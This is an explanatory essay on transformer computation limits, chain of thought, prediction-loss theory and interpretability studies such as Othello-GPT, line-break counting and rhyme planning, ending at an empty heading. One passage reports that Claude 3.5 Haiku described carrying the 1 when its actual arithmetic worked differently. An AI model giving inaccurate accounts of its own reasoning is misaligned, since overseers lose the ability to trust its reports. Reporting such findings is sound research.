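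Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gives similar advice for a different reason. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he recommends that people repeatedly remind themselves how these systems work. When someone gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", he writes, they are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of text, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer.

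This way of thinking helps people get better results. A bare question followed by its answer may be unlikely text, whereas plays and film scripts contain many exchanges between named speakers. Shanahan explains that a developer can therefore put a short, hidden sample dialogue before the user's question to make the model more likely to continue with a suitable answer.

Keeping the mechanism in view also helps us notice that a language model on its own cannot check its words against the world. In a follow-up, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan gives the example of asking whether a pot is full of water. A simple chatbot cannot look, but a system that adds a camera and a robot body to the same kind of model may be able to, so the limit comes from the set-up rather than from next-token prediction.

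Shanahan does not conclude that the models have narrow abilities. His 2022 paper lists, among the surprising facts about them, that a good enough predictor can handle a great many tasks that demand intelligence in people. Some readers still took him to be dismissing the models. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) objects that calling them next-token predictors leaves too much out, since users would not be satisfied with just any next token. Shanahan replied in the follow-up that he had not meant to support deflationary views of what the models can do.

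Researchers who work with logic and probability often make a different contrast, between fitting a function and reasoning with a model, meaning an explicit description of how something works. Judea Pearl illustrates it with navigation. A driver with a map can work out a detour around a closed road, which a driver with only a list of turns can't do. Extending the list to cover every possible set of closures would be impractical, because 100 roads that may each be open or closed have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

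The driver with the map is computing a function too. The function's inputs are the starting point, the destination and the closed roads, and its output is a route. The drivers still differ, because one has stored answers and the other has a procedure that uses a description of the roads. Fitting a network to examples of routes could in principle produce either stored answers or such a procedure. If a network reliably handled combinations of closures that were not in its examples, it could not be using a stored list, and some part of it would have to serve the same purpose as the map. Whether the network can contain such a part depends on how much computation it can do before it answers.

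## What a network of fixed size can compute

A language model does the same amount of arithmetic on an easy question as on a hard one of equal length. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) reports that a small Llama model performed exactly 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on each of two 17-token prompts, one asking for an explanation of renewable energy and the other for a number that satisfies an equation. Since the amount of arithmetic doesn't increase with difficulty, some problems should need more than one pass through the network provides, and computer scientists know a good deal about which problems those are.

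### One pass through the layers

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and sends all the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes what was collected, with all positions handled at the same time. Layer 5 can use only what layer 4 produced, so a long series of calculations that each depend on the previous result has to be spread over many layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so each pass runs 96 rounds of calculation, each with a fixed number of smaller steps. These numbers are the same whether the prompt has ten tokens or a thousand, because the extra tokens are processed in parallel.

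Circuits give a precise way to study what a network of fixed size can compute. A circuit consists of gates joined by wires, and each gate takes in 0s and 1s and outputs a 0 or a 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how long the work takes if gates act at the same time whenever they can.

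Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0. A problem belongs to TC0 if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length. The circuits may get wider as the input grows, but the number of gates must stay below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. Each gate compares the number of its inputs that are 1 with a threshold. For example, a gate that checks for at most three 1s outputs 0 for the input 110011, which contains four.

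TC0 includes sorting a list, adding a long column of numbers and multiplying two numbers with thousands of digits. Circuits of fixed depth can do these tasks because most of the work can happen in parallel. TC0 probably excludes finding an exact solution to a system of linear equations and deciding whether a set of logical rules can all hold at once.

The proof assumes that the number of bits in each value inside the network is proportional to the logarithm of the prompt's length. A million-token prompt would need about 20 bits, enough to number every position. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone uses in practice, so more precise arithmetic would not remove the limit.

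Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit comes with the transformer's main advantage, which is that the computation for all positions runs in parallel. This lets developers train transformers on enormous amounts of text, but any equally parallel design will probably have a similar limit.

The paper notes that the theorem concerns inputs that grow without bound, so a given network may well solve a hard problem when n is small. The theorem also does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as every chatbot does when writing a reply.

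### Five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone makes n swaps, each between two cups. The problem is to work out the final order from the list of swaps.

Counting the swaps doesn't tell us where each cup ends up, because the order of the swaps matters. If the cups are A, B and C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. By contrast, to tell whether a light switch has changed position after n flips, we only need to know whether n is odd or even, and a circuit with threshold gates can compute that at a fixed depth.

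A circuit can track the cups faster by combining swaps than by going through them one by one. Swaps 1 and 2 together amount to a single rearrangement, as do swaps 3 and 4, and the circuit can work out all these pairs at once. It can then combine the pairs into fours, the fours into eights and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so the depth still grows with n, but only in proportion to its logarithm. The class NC1 consists of the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve at such a depth, and it contains all of TC0.

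Probably no method works at a fixed depth for every n, because the cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC1. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses the classic result that a very shallow circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a question about rearranging five objects. Any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps, so allowing only swaps doesn't make the problem easier. If a network of fixed depth could track the cups for every n, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most researchers believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it.

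With four cups or fewer, a circuit of fixed depth can solve the problem because the problem breaks down into a short series of counting problems. Five cups can't be handled this way, for the same algebraic reason that fifth-degree equations have no general formula. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) therefore uses the rearrangements of five objects as its example of an inherently sequential task.

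The assumption that TC0 differs from NC1 is unproven, and another widely used belief about the limits of computation is now in doubt. Hundreds of studies rely on the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture from about 25 years ago that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced that one of their AI models disproved it. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review of the announcements. Proofs that problems are hard have also begun to appear. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), an OpenAI model proved that checking whether all items in a list are different takes a circuit whose size grows faster than the list, the first bound of that kind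 after decades of attempts. This result doesn't show that TC0 differs from NC1, because a shallow circuit can do the check by comparing all the pairs at once.

For a network on a real chip, the assumption may not be needed. If every number in the network has a fixed length however long the prompt is, a single pass falls into a smaller class, AC0, whose gates cannot count. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can't determine whether a long string contains an even number of 1s. That problem is in NC1, so these circuits can't track five cups for every n either.

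In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the limits of real networks by training small transformers on sequences of rearrangements of five objects, using the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. During training, the networks received the correct running result at every position, so lack of feedback does not explain their failures. In one pass, a network with two layers could correctly process about 8 rearrangements, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Doubling the number of layers nearly quadrupled the length a network could handle, but every network still had a limit, and giving it a longer input did not change that limit.

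### Writing the order after each swap

The problem becomes easy for a network that can write. Here are six swaps, with the cups starting in the order A B C D E:

| Swap | Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | A E D C B |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | A D E C B |
| 6 | 4 and 5 | A D E B C |

Each line depends only on the line above it and one swap, so a model that writes one line at a time needs to do very little in each pass and can continue until it has handled every swap. The network has the same number of layers as before, but the result from its last layer is fed back to the first layer as text, so the next pass can build on it.

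Merrill and Sabharwal returned to the question in 2023. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* shows that the benefit of written steps depends on how fast their number grows with the length of the input.

| Written steps | Steps if n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log n | About 10 | Slightly more at best, and still only problems that need very little memory |
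| In proportion to n | About 1,000 | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as tracking the cups |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. Computer scientists commonly use P to define what is feasible to compute, so the last row is a strong result. It also establishes that a transformer limited to that many steps cannot solve any problem outside P.

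In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of rules and a long tape of cells. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right and changes its internal state. The transformer writes one token for each step, recording the new state, the symbol and the direction of the move. Attention computes the machine's current position by adding up all the moves so far, and it retrieves the current cell's contents from the most recent token that recorded a symbol written there. The text therefore serves as the tape, and simulating t steps takes t tokens, plus the tokens needed to write out the answer.

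This construction uses an idealised kind of attention and slightly changes how transformers normally rescale their numbers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that a transformer with a constant number of layers and finite precision can solve inherently serial problems with a chain of thought.

He and colleagues also tested the effect of the chain. Small transformers they had trained to write the running result were right every time, even on the longest sequences tested, which had 128 rearrangements. When they replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template just before the answer, accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 possibilities.

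A chain gives the network more positions to compute with and lets later steps use earlier results. Filler provides only the extra positions, because its content does not depend on anything the network has worked out, and all of the extra computation happens in parallel within one pass. He and colleagues prove that such padding cannot make a transformer more accurate than the best shallow circuit, however it was trained. Filler may still help on tasks that split into parallel parts. The same bound applies to models that run a constant number of extra rounds on their internal numbers instead of writing tokens. If the number of hidden rounds can grow with the input, the bound no longer applies, although errors may then build up. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, constructs a case in which the squared error after eight hidden steps is eight times that after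 one.

Larger models also depend on their chains. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, a version of the task written in words, in which an object is turned from one orientation to another. With its full chain, the model was right 62% of the time for four turns and 29% for eight. With filler or nothing in place of the chain, it was never right more than 3% of the time. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, erasing the chain lowered the scores of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points. This second result is weaker evidence of a limit, since nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on competition problems. The models had also learned to work with a chain, and a network trained to answer at once might do better without one.

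### What a network can learn to do with its chain

Merrill and Sabharwal say that their positive results are about what some setting of the weights could do. As with the universal approximation theorem, nothing guarantees that training will find such a setting. For example, a transformer that writes one line per turn could in principle follow any number of turns, but past eight turns none of the Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-32B, got more than 7.5% right, even with the whole chain.

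Limited depth does not explain all of the small networks' failures. He and his colleagues trained some to write only every second result, or every fourth, and so on, and all of these did no better than guessing. The four-layer network could follow about 30 rearrangements in a single pass, so it had enough depth when the gaps were short, but training did not find the right weights. They also tried another group of rearrangements that is simple enough for a shallow circuit, and the networks without a chain still learned only part of the method and guessed the rest.

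A chain can make learning easier, though. If the training text for the cup problem contains only the swaps and the final order, the network has to learn the whole procedure from its result. If the text also contains the order after each swap, each prediction requires applying only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal point to a 2023 paper by Eran Malach, *Auto-regressive Next-Token Predictors Are Universal Learners*, as a possible starting point for a theory of what transformers can learn to do with intermediate steps.

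### Adding a memory

A real model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so its chain of thought cannot serve as an endless tape, but a program around the model can supply the missing memory. Merrill and Sabharwal credit an earlier result of this kind to Dale Schuurmans, whose 2023 paper is titled "Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal." A universal system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and storage.

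A memory makes such a difference because the model only has to get a finite table of rules right. At each step, the program gives the model the simulated machine's current state and the contents of one memory cell. The model outputs a new symbol for the cell, a new state and a direction to move, and the program carries these out and repeats the process. The table can be tiny, since computer scientists have found universal Turing machines with 15 states and two symbols, which means at most 30 cases.

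A network with fixed weights can be the rule-following part of a system that computes anything computable. That refutes the claim that a finite formula can do only a finite number of things. But a printed card with 30 lines of rules could fill the same role, so the result is much less impressive than it sounds. Universality also doesn't show whether the model would come up with a useful program, or how long the program would take to run.

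### The argument of "Hallucination Stations"

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka use the fixed amount of arithmetic per pass to argue for a much broader limit. Their argument goes like this:

1. For a prompt of N tokens, a language model performs roughly N² × d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers for each token. The content of the prompt makes no difference.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that. The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, guarantees that such tasks exist.
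3. A model cannot finish a task in fewer steps than the task requires, so it will get these tasks wrong, or be right only by accident.
4. An agent built on a language model has the same limit, and so does a second agent that checks the first one's work.

The argument goes wrong at its first step, which counts the operations behind one token, because a reply of a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes. One of the examples in *Hallucination Stations* is to list every string of k tokens from a vocabulary of two. For k = 20 there are 1,048,576 strings, so a model that wrote them all would run at least a million passes. Sikka and Sikka mention that each token comes from its own calculation but dismiss this, arguing that picking likely tokens is not the same as carrying out the task. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is a direct counterexample, because the tokens its transformer picks are the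 steps of the computation. With this construction, a transformer can do a task that takes a Turing machine n³ steps by writing about n³ tokens.

Their matrix example has a further problem. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, so they conclude that a model can't multiply large enough matrices. But the two matrices contain 2n² numbers. If the prompt lists them, N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is always more than n³. By their own count, the model has more than enough operations for the schoolbook method. Faster methods also exist, and the OpenAI model whose proof Infobae describes showed that the true exponent is 9/4, not 3. An upper bound on one method doesn't establish how many operations the task requires, and the time hierarchy theorem guarantees only that hard tasks exist, not that this is one of them.

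A task's depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another, is a better guide to what a single pass can't do than its total number of operations. Matrix multiplication takes many operations but little depth, because a circuit can compute all the entries of the answer at the same time. Tracking five cups through n moves takes only about n operations, a tiny part of what a pass can perform, but a single pass probably can't do it for every n.

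The claim about checking also needs more support. Its proponents give the example of confirming that a salesperson's route through 20 cities is the shortest, which would mean comparing about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. They acknowledge that this assumes no shortcuts, but a standard method from the 1960s solves the 20-city problem exactly in roughly 400 million steps. A laptop can do that in seconds, and an agent that can run code can use the method. For many other tasks, checking is far easier than solving. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of a logical formula with many variables. Finding values that make it true can be extremely hard, but anyone can check a proposed set of values by putting them in.

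Sikka and Sikka accept that several models together, or a model combined with other software, can do more than one model alone. They doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, for two reasons, though they leave a rigorous analysis for later. The first is that a single reasoning step might itself be too hard for a single pass. That is true of a badly chosen step, but the model can write smaller steps instead. The second is that models can write only a limited number of reasoning tokens, far fewer than many tasks need. This reason is sound, because a model with no tools and a cap on the length of its reply can do only a bounded amount of arithmetic, and some tasks need more, such as listing all the strings when k is 40. But the limit comes from the cap, and a developer can raise the cap or let the model run a program.

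*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) raises a similar caution about other impossibility theorems for language models. Many of these theorems rely on a diagonal argument, as does the time hierarchy theorem. In a diagonal argument, the proof constructs a problem that defeats every machine on a list. This shows that a failure exists, but not how often anyone will encounter it.

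### A person without paper

Only some of these limits apply to people. A person who hears the swaps one at a time can track five cups without paper by remembering the current order and updating it after each swap. This takes longer as n grows, and attention eventually slips, but the method has no maximum number of swaps. Signals in a brain can pass through the same circuits repeatedly before the person speaks. The nearest human equivalent of a single pass is having to answer immediately, and nobody can work through a hundred swaps in half a second.

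People are at a disadvantage in memory. The Volokh Conspiracy's *God, ... Some of Your Early Work on Neural Networks Was Genuinely Groundbreaking* (2025) quotes a satirical dialogue from the blog Astral Codex Ten in which God defends human beings against the charge that they don't really understand mathematics. He says that without a scratchpad they can hold only "seven plus or minus two chunks of information", a familiar estimate from psychology. That is enough to track five cups but not to multiply two 20-digit numbers, because the usual method produces 400 small products. Most people would need paper for much shorter numbers. A circuit of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length, so a single pass has the advantage here in principle, though a particular trained model may not manage it.

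Other limits apply to people as well as language models. Cao and Vempala consider the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". It is easy to write such sentences for a training set by picking two primes, multiplying them and putting the product first. Completing the sentence requires factoring the product, and no known method does that efficiently on an ordinary computer when the primes are large and random. Cao and Vempala show that any language model of bounded size will fail once the numbers pass some threshold, assuming that factoring is as hard as it seems. Writing out the steps would not help, because there would be too many to complete, and a person with unlimited paper would fail for the same reason.

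## What minimising prediction loss produces inside a network

A network large enough for a task may still contain no method for it. Training determines which method the weights encode, and a base model is trained only to predict well. Researchers can examine what trained predictors compute to check whether this training produces only shallow habits about which words tend to follow which. Many people conclude that it must, which assumes a particular view of how a loss shapes a network.

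### The loss selects the weights

The fitted line no longer used the squared error once training had set its slope, and a trained language model likewise doesn't use cross-entropy. The model can't calculate cross-entropy while a person is using the chatbot, because there is no correct next token to compare its predictions with.

People who say that a model "only tries to predict the next token" treat the training objective as the trained network's own aim. Training favours weights that reduce prediction loss, much as natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, whether or not any animal has that aim. This explains why the network has the weights it has, but it doesn't tell us what those weights compute.

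Zack Davis made this point in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky had warned that even thorough training on an exact loss function doesn't make an AI represent that loss internally and keep pursuing it in new circumstances. Davis agreed but found the warning odd, since he saw no reason to expect or want such a representation. A loss function also means nothing without data, because a squared error has to be the error of something. He suspected the warning came from picturing training as a failed attempt to give a goal to an agent inside the network. He thought people were more likely to build agents deliberately, with function approximators as parts, though he granted that functions are too general to rule out a network that contains an agent.

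Some of this disagreement was about words, since Yudkowsky's "loss function" can be read as the loss together with the data. One reply went further by considering a network with the lowest possible average loss on the training distribution, the source the examples come from. On inputs from that source, the network's outputs are the best possible as measured by the loss, whether or not anything inside the network represents the loss. The loss doesn't constrain the network on inputs that the source never produces.

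Formulas that fit the three data points equally well can give very different outputs elsewhere. The formula y = 1.79x + 5(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) gives the same outputs as the fitted line at 1, 2 and 3, because the added term is zero there, so its loss is also the same. At x = 4, the line returns about 7.1 and the longer formula about 37.1. Which formula a learning method produces therefore depends on the kind of formula people chose to fit and the way the training program searches. Together, these give the method its inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some functions over others that fit equally well.

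Minimising prediction loss also does not fully determine what happens inside the network. Hong constructs a model that predicts the next token perfectly while part of its internal state drifts at random. The drift does not affect the loss because the output step ignores that part of the state. Another reply to Davis gave the example of games, where looking several moves ahead would lower the loss, so training might well select a network that looks ahead.

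### From one token to many

The probability that a model assigns to a whole document is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A model with perfect next-token probabilities therefore also has perfect probabilities for whole documents, even though it predicts only one token at a time.

Real models' predictions are slightly wrong, and small errors add up. An excess loss of 0.01 bits per token comes to 10 bits over 1,000 tokens. A model could therefore predict single tokens almost perfectly and still write passages that differ noticeably from real text. In December 2025, Cao and Vempala published a theorem about when this can happen.

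A test reads a document up to some point, together with the next k tokens, and outputs 0 or 1. It might check whether a sum is right or a sentence is grammatical. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and how often it does so on the real ones. If 2% of the sums in the training text are wrong and 12% of the model's are, a test that outputs 1 for wrong sums has an advantage of 0.1.

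The theorem concerns recurrent networks, which read tokens one by one and carry an internal state forward. For any given window of k tokens, tolerance ε, and maximum size and running time for the tests, minimising next-token loss over recurrent networks of a suitable size gives a model against which no test within those limits has an advantage greater than ε. The required network size grows only as a fixed power of k, 1/ε and the size of the tests, and it doesn't depend on the length of the documents.

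The proof works by turning any successful test into a better model:

1. Suppose some test has an advantage of α. Make the continuations that it flags less likely, by multiplying their probabilities by e^(−α) and rescaling. This lowers the loss per token by at least α²/4k, measured with natural logarithms. For α = 0.1 and k = 10, that is 0.00025.
2. A somewhat larger recurrent network can carry out this correction, by including the test as a component and running through the possible continuations.
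3. So if a somewhat larger network can't lower the loss by that much, no such test exists.
4. Large drops can't go on for ever, because the loss starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero. Cao and Vempala pick the starting size at random from a range ten times as long as the greatest possible number of large drops, which gives at least a 90% chance of landing on a size where the loss has levelled off.

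Minimising the loss deals with all the tests at once, so nobody has to know which ones matter. If a small recurrent network can check a derivation that fits in the window, the trained model must produce correct derivations about as often as they appear in the training text.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It covers recurrent networks, not transformers, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at a given size, which gradient descent may not do. It uses the average loss over the whole training distribution, so it doesn't establish how many documents a developer would need. The text before the window must also come from that distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover unusual prompts. The model may also be impossibly slow. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound on its running time is around 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the time limit for the tests, ignoring constants. Cao and Vempala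 think a slowdown like this is unavoidable for certain texts, such as numbers followed by their prime factors.

The theorem therefore refutes the claim that a next-token objective can reward only short-range habits. It doesn't establish what any existing model has learned.

### An Othello board and a clock

Othello is a game in which two players place black and white tiles on an 8 × 8 board, and each move turns over some of the opponent's tiles. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, that researchers trained only on lists of moves. Each token names the square where a player put a tile. The lists don't contain the board, the rules or which tiles turned over. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the trained model still reliably produced legal moves.

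To find out how, the researchers used probes, which are small separate networks trained to predict some fact from another network's internal numbers. They trained one probe for each of the 64 squares to classify that square as black, white or empty, and the probes recovered the board with high accuracy.

A successful probe is, by itself, weak evidence that a network uses the information the probe finds. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. The ripples contain the information, but the pond doesn't use it. To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes accordingly. The Othello researchers did this by altering the model's internal numbers to match a different board, and its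 predicted moves changed to suit that board.

The probes had to be nonlinear, so they might have computed some of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removed much of this doubt. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, does poorly at reading "black" and "white" but succeeds at reading "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. This code is more useful for predicting moves because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is. Intervening on this simpler code also changed which moves the model predicted. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the investigation on seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found further evidence that such models learn to represent the board.

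In a still simpler case, researchers worked out the whole procedure. The task was modular addition, in which counting starts again at 0 after the highest number, much as on a clock face. With the numbers 0 to 112, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums, and it eventually got the rest right as well. In 2023 they reported that it used trigonometry to compute the sums.

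The network represents each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number. It then combines two numbers with an identity from school mathematics:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

This gives the cosine of the angle for a + b. For every candidate answer c, the network then computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is exactly 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other. With k = 1, the number next to the right answer scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. With k = 41, that neighbour scores −0.65, but some other wrong answer scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer scores high on all five.

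The training data contained sums and their answers, with no angles or cosines. Gradient descent arrived at this method because it gives a low loss on those examples, and the method also gives correct answers for sums that were not in the training data.

Larger models have other ways to add. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model works out 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that the total is near 92, while the other works out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about what training has produced.

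### Counting characters

Othello-GPT and the clock network are small models trained on artificial tasks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks, an ability it learned from ordinary text. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although its input consists of tokens whose lengths are not given.

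In one of the study's examples, the lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. If the next word is "tin", the line grows to 46 characters with the space, so the word fits. If it is "aluminum", the line would reach 51 characters, so the right prediction is a line break. The model therefore has to anticipate the next word to predict whether a line break comes first.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model keeps the running count as a position along a curve. The curve twists through six dimensions of the model's internal state, which account for 95% of its variation as the count goes from 1 to 150. A second curve represents the width of the line. Attention steps rotate one curve relative to the other so that they match when the end of the line is a certain distance away. Several of these steps, with different offsets, together give a good estimate of the space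 left. The model then combines this estimate with the length of the word it is about to predict.

The researchers tested this account by interfering with the mechanism. Deleting the six dimensions made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Replacing the stored count with the count for a different position changed whether the model broke the line. They also found "visual illusions", strings of characters that disrupt the counting.

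Probe estimates of the model's character count are typically off by about five characters, which suggests that the model's own record is somewhat imprecise. Still, the model adapted to every line width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line. Training produced this character counter without anyone specifying it, because counting characters lowers the loss on text with a fixed line width.

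### Rhymes chosen in advance

Also in 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku often settles on a rhyme before it writes the line. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with a line ending in "rabbit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) sets out the evidence. Internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the first word of the new line. When the researchers suppressed this activity and added activity representing "green", the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding activity representing a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found words chosen in advance in only about half of the poems they examined.

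Looking ahead is compatible with next-token training. In a transformer, computation at later positions uses results from earlier ones, so gradient descent also adjusts the computation at a line break to improve predictions many tokens later. Looking ahead can even help predict the next token. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun that hasn't appeared yet.

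*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on sentences like this one. The two smallest always predicted "a". The largest predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and it contained activity for "accountant" before it produced the article. Switching this activity off made "an" less likely. The middle-sized models often failed, but multiplying the corresponding activity by five greatly improved their predictions, so they had part of the mechanism but used it too weakly.

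Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets and got a different result. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom shaped the earlier words of the line to lead up to it.

Other researchers disagree about how common the ability is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, based on experiments that push a model's internal state towards a particular rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in three families of models. But when they swapped that state for one from a different poem, only the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 depended on it. Jacopin looked at four open models of at most 2.6 billion weights and found nothing like the Anthropic result. In 703 of 720 samples, adding a word at the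 line break just made it the first word of the next line. Replacing the whole internal state at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

Differences in method probably explain some of this conflict. Pushing a model towards a rhyme shows that it would respond to such a signal, while swapping in the state from another poem tests whether the model relies on a signal of its own. Jacopin also had to search for the relevant activity differently from Lindsey and colleagues, and doesn't claim to have refuted them. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so its planning may not come from prediction alone.

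Even with these doubts, the comparison is evidence against inferring how a model works from its training objective. All of these models were first trained to predict the next token, but some appear to choose the rhyme first and write towards it, while others find a rhyme when they reach the end of the line, and no one could have predicted which models would do which from the objective alone.

### Orbits without forces

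Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, which also applies to problems that Kepler's rules don't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same advance.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of the planets. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems outside its training data. (R² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.) They then trained the same network a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. A network that already worked with forces internally should need only a few examples to learn this.

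Its force predictions were poor. The researchers then had a program search for a formula that summarised the predictions, and it found a different one for each sample of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

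In a related test, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on Othello games, then gave them small new tasks in which the answer depended only on the board. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, a network that relies on the board should give the same answer for both. The transformer did so about 70% of the time, no better than a transformer with no training on Othello. The four other designs they tried did improve with training but stayed well short of perfect. When the researchers trained a network to output the board, it often got tiles wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

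This fits the training objective closely. Two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction, so distinguishing them does little to reduce the loss. The earlier interventions show that Othello-GPT uses information about the board to choose moves, which is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' finding that such information needn't determine what a network learns next.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure with orbits to human design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, tokens for neighbouring positions were no more related than any other two, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it did so only partly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token had an R² of about 0.86, which is too rough for calculating distances.

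Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The network then predicted well. It had learned to describe orbits as ellipses, as Kepler did, and its internal state contained the dimensions of each ellipse almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.998.

To get Newton, they had to restrict what the network could see. When it received only the last two positions, its internal state contained the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999. The reason is that two points don't determine an ellipse. For a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

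2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration comes from gravity. With 100 earlier positions, the network can fit the ellipse and has less need of the force. The network that saw more positions was also the more accurate one, because fitting a whole curve tolerates noise better. The loss therefore favoured Kepler's method, and a limit on the input produced Newton's.

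Their evidence is also incomplete, because it comes from linear probes without interventions, on simpler orbits than those in the original study. It shows that the force is present in the network's activations, but not that the network uses it.

Requiring forces also made the test harder than it looks. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but the planet's path hardly does, because a heavier planet is pulled harder but also takes more force to turn. Jupiter moves the Sun by less than the width of one of the 7,000 bins. A network could therefore predict every orbit in such data with almost no information about the planets' masses. This doesn't explain why formulas left out distance entirely, but it does mean that part of what the test required had little bearing on the prediction task.

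### Errors that the objective predicts

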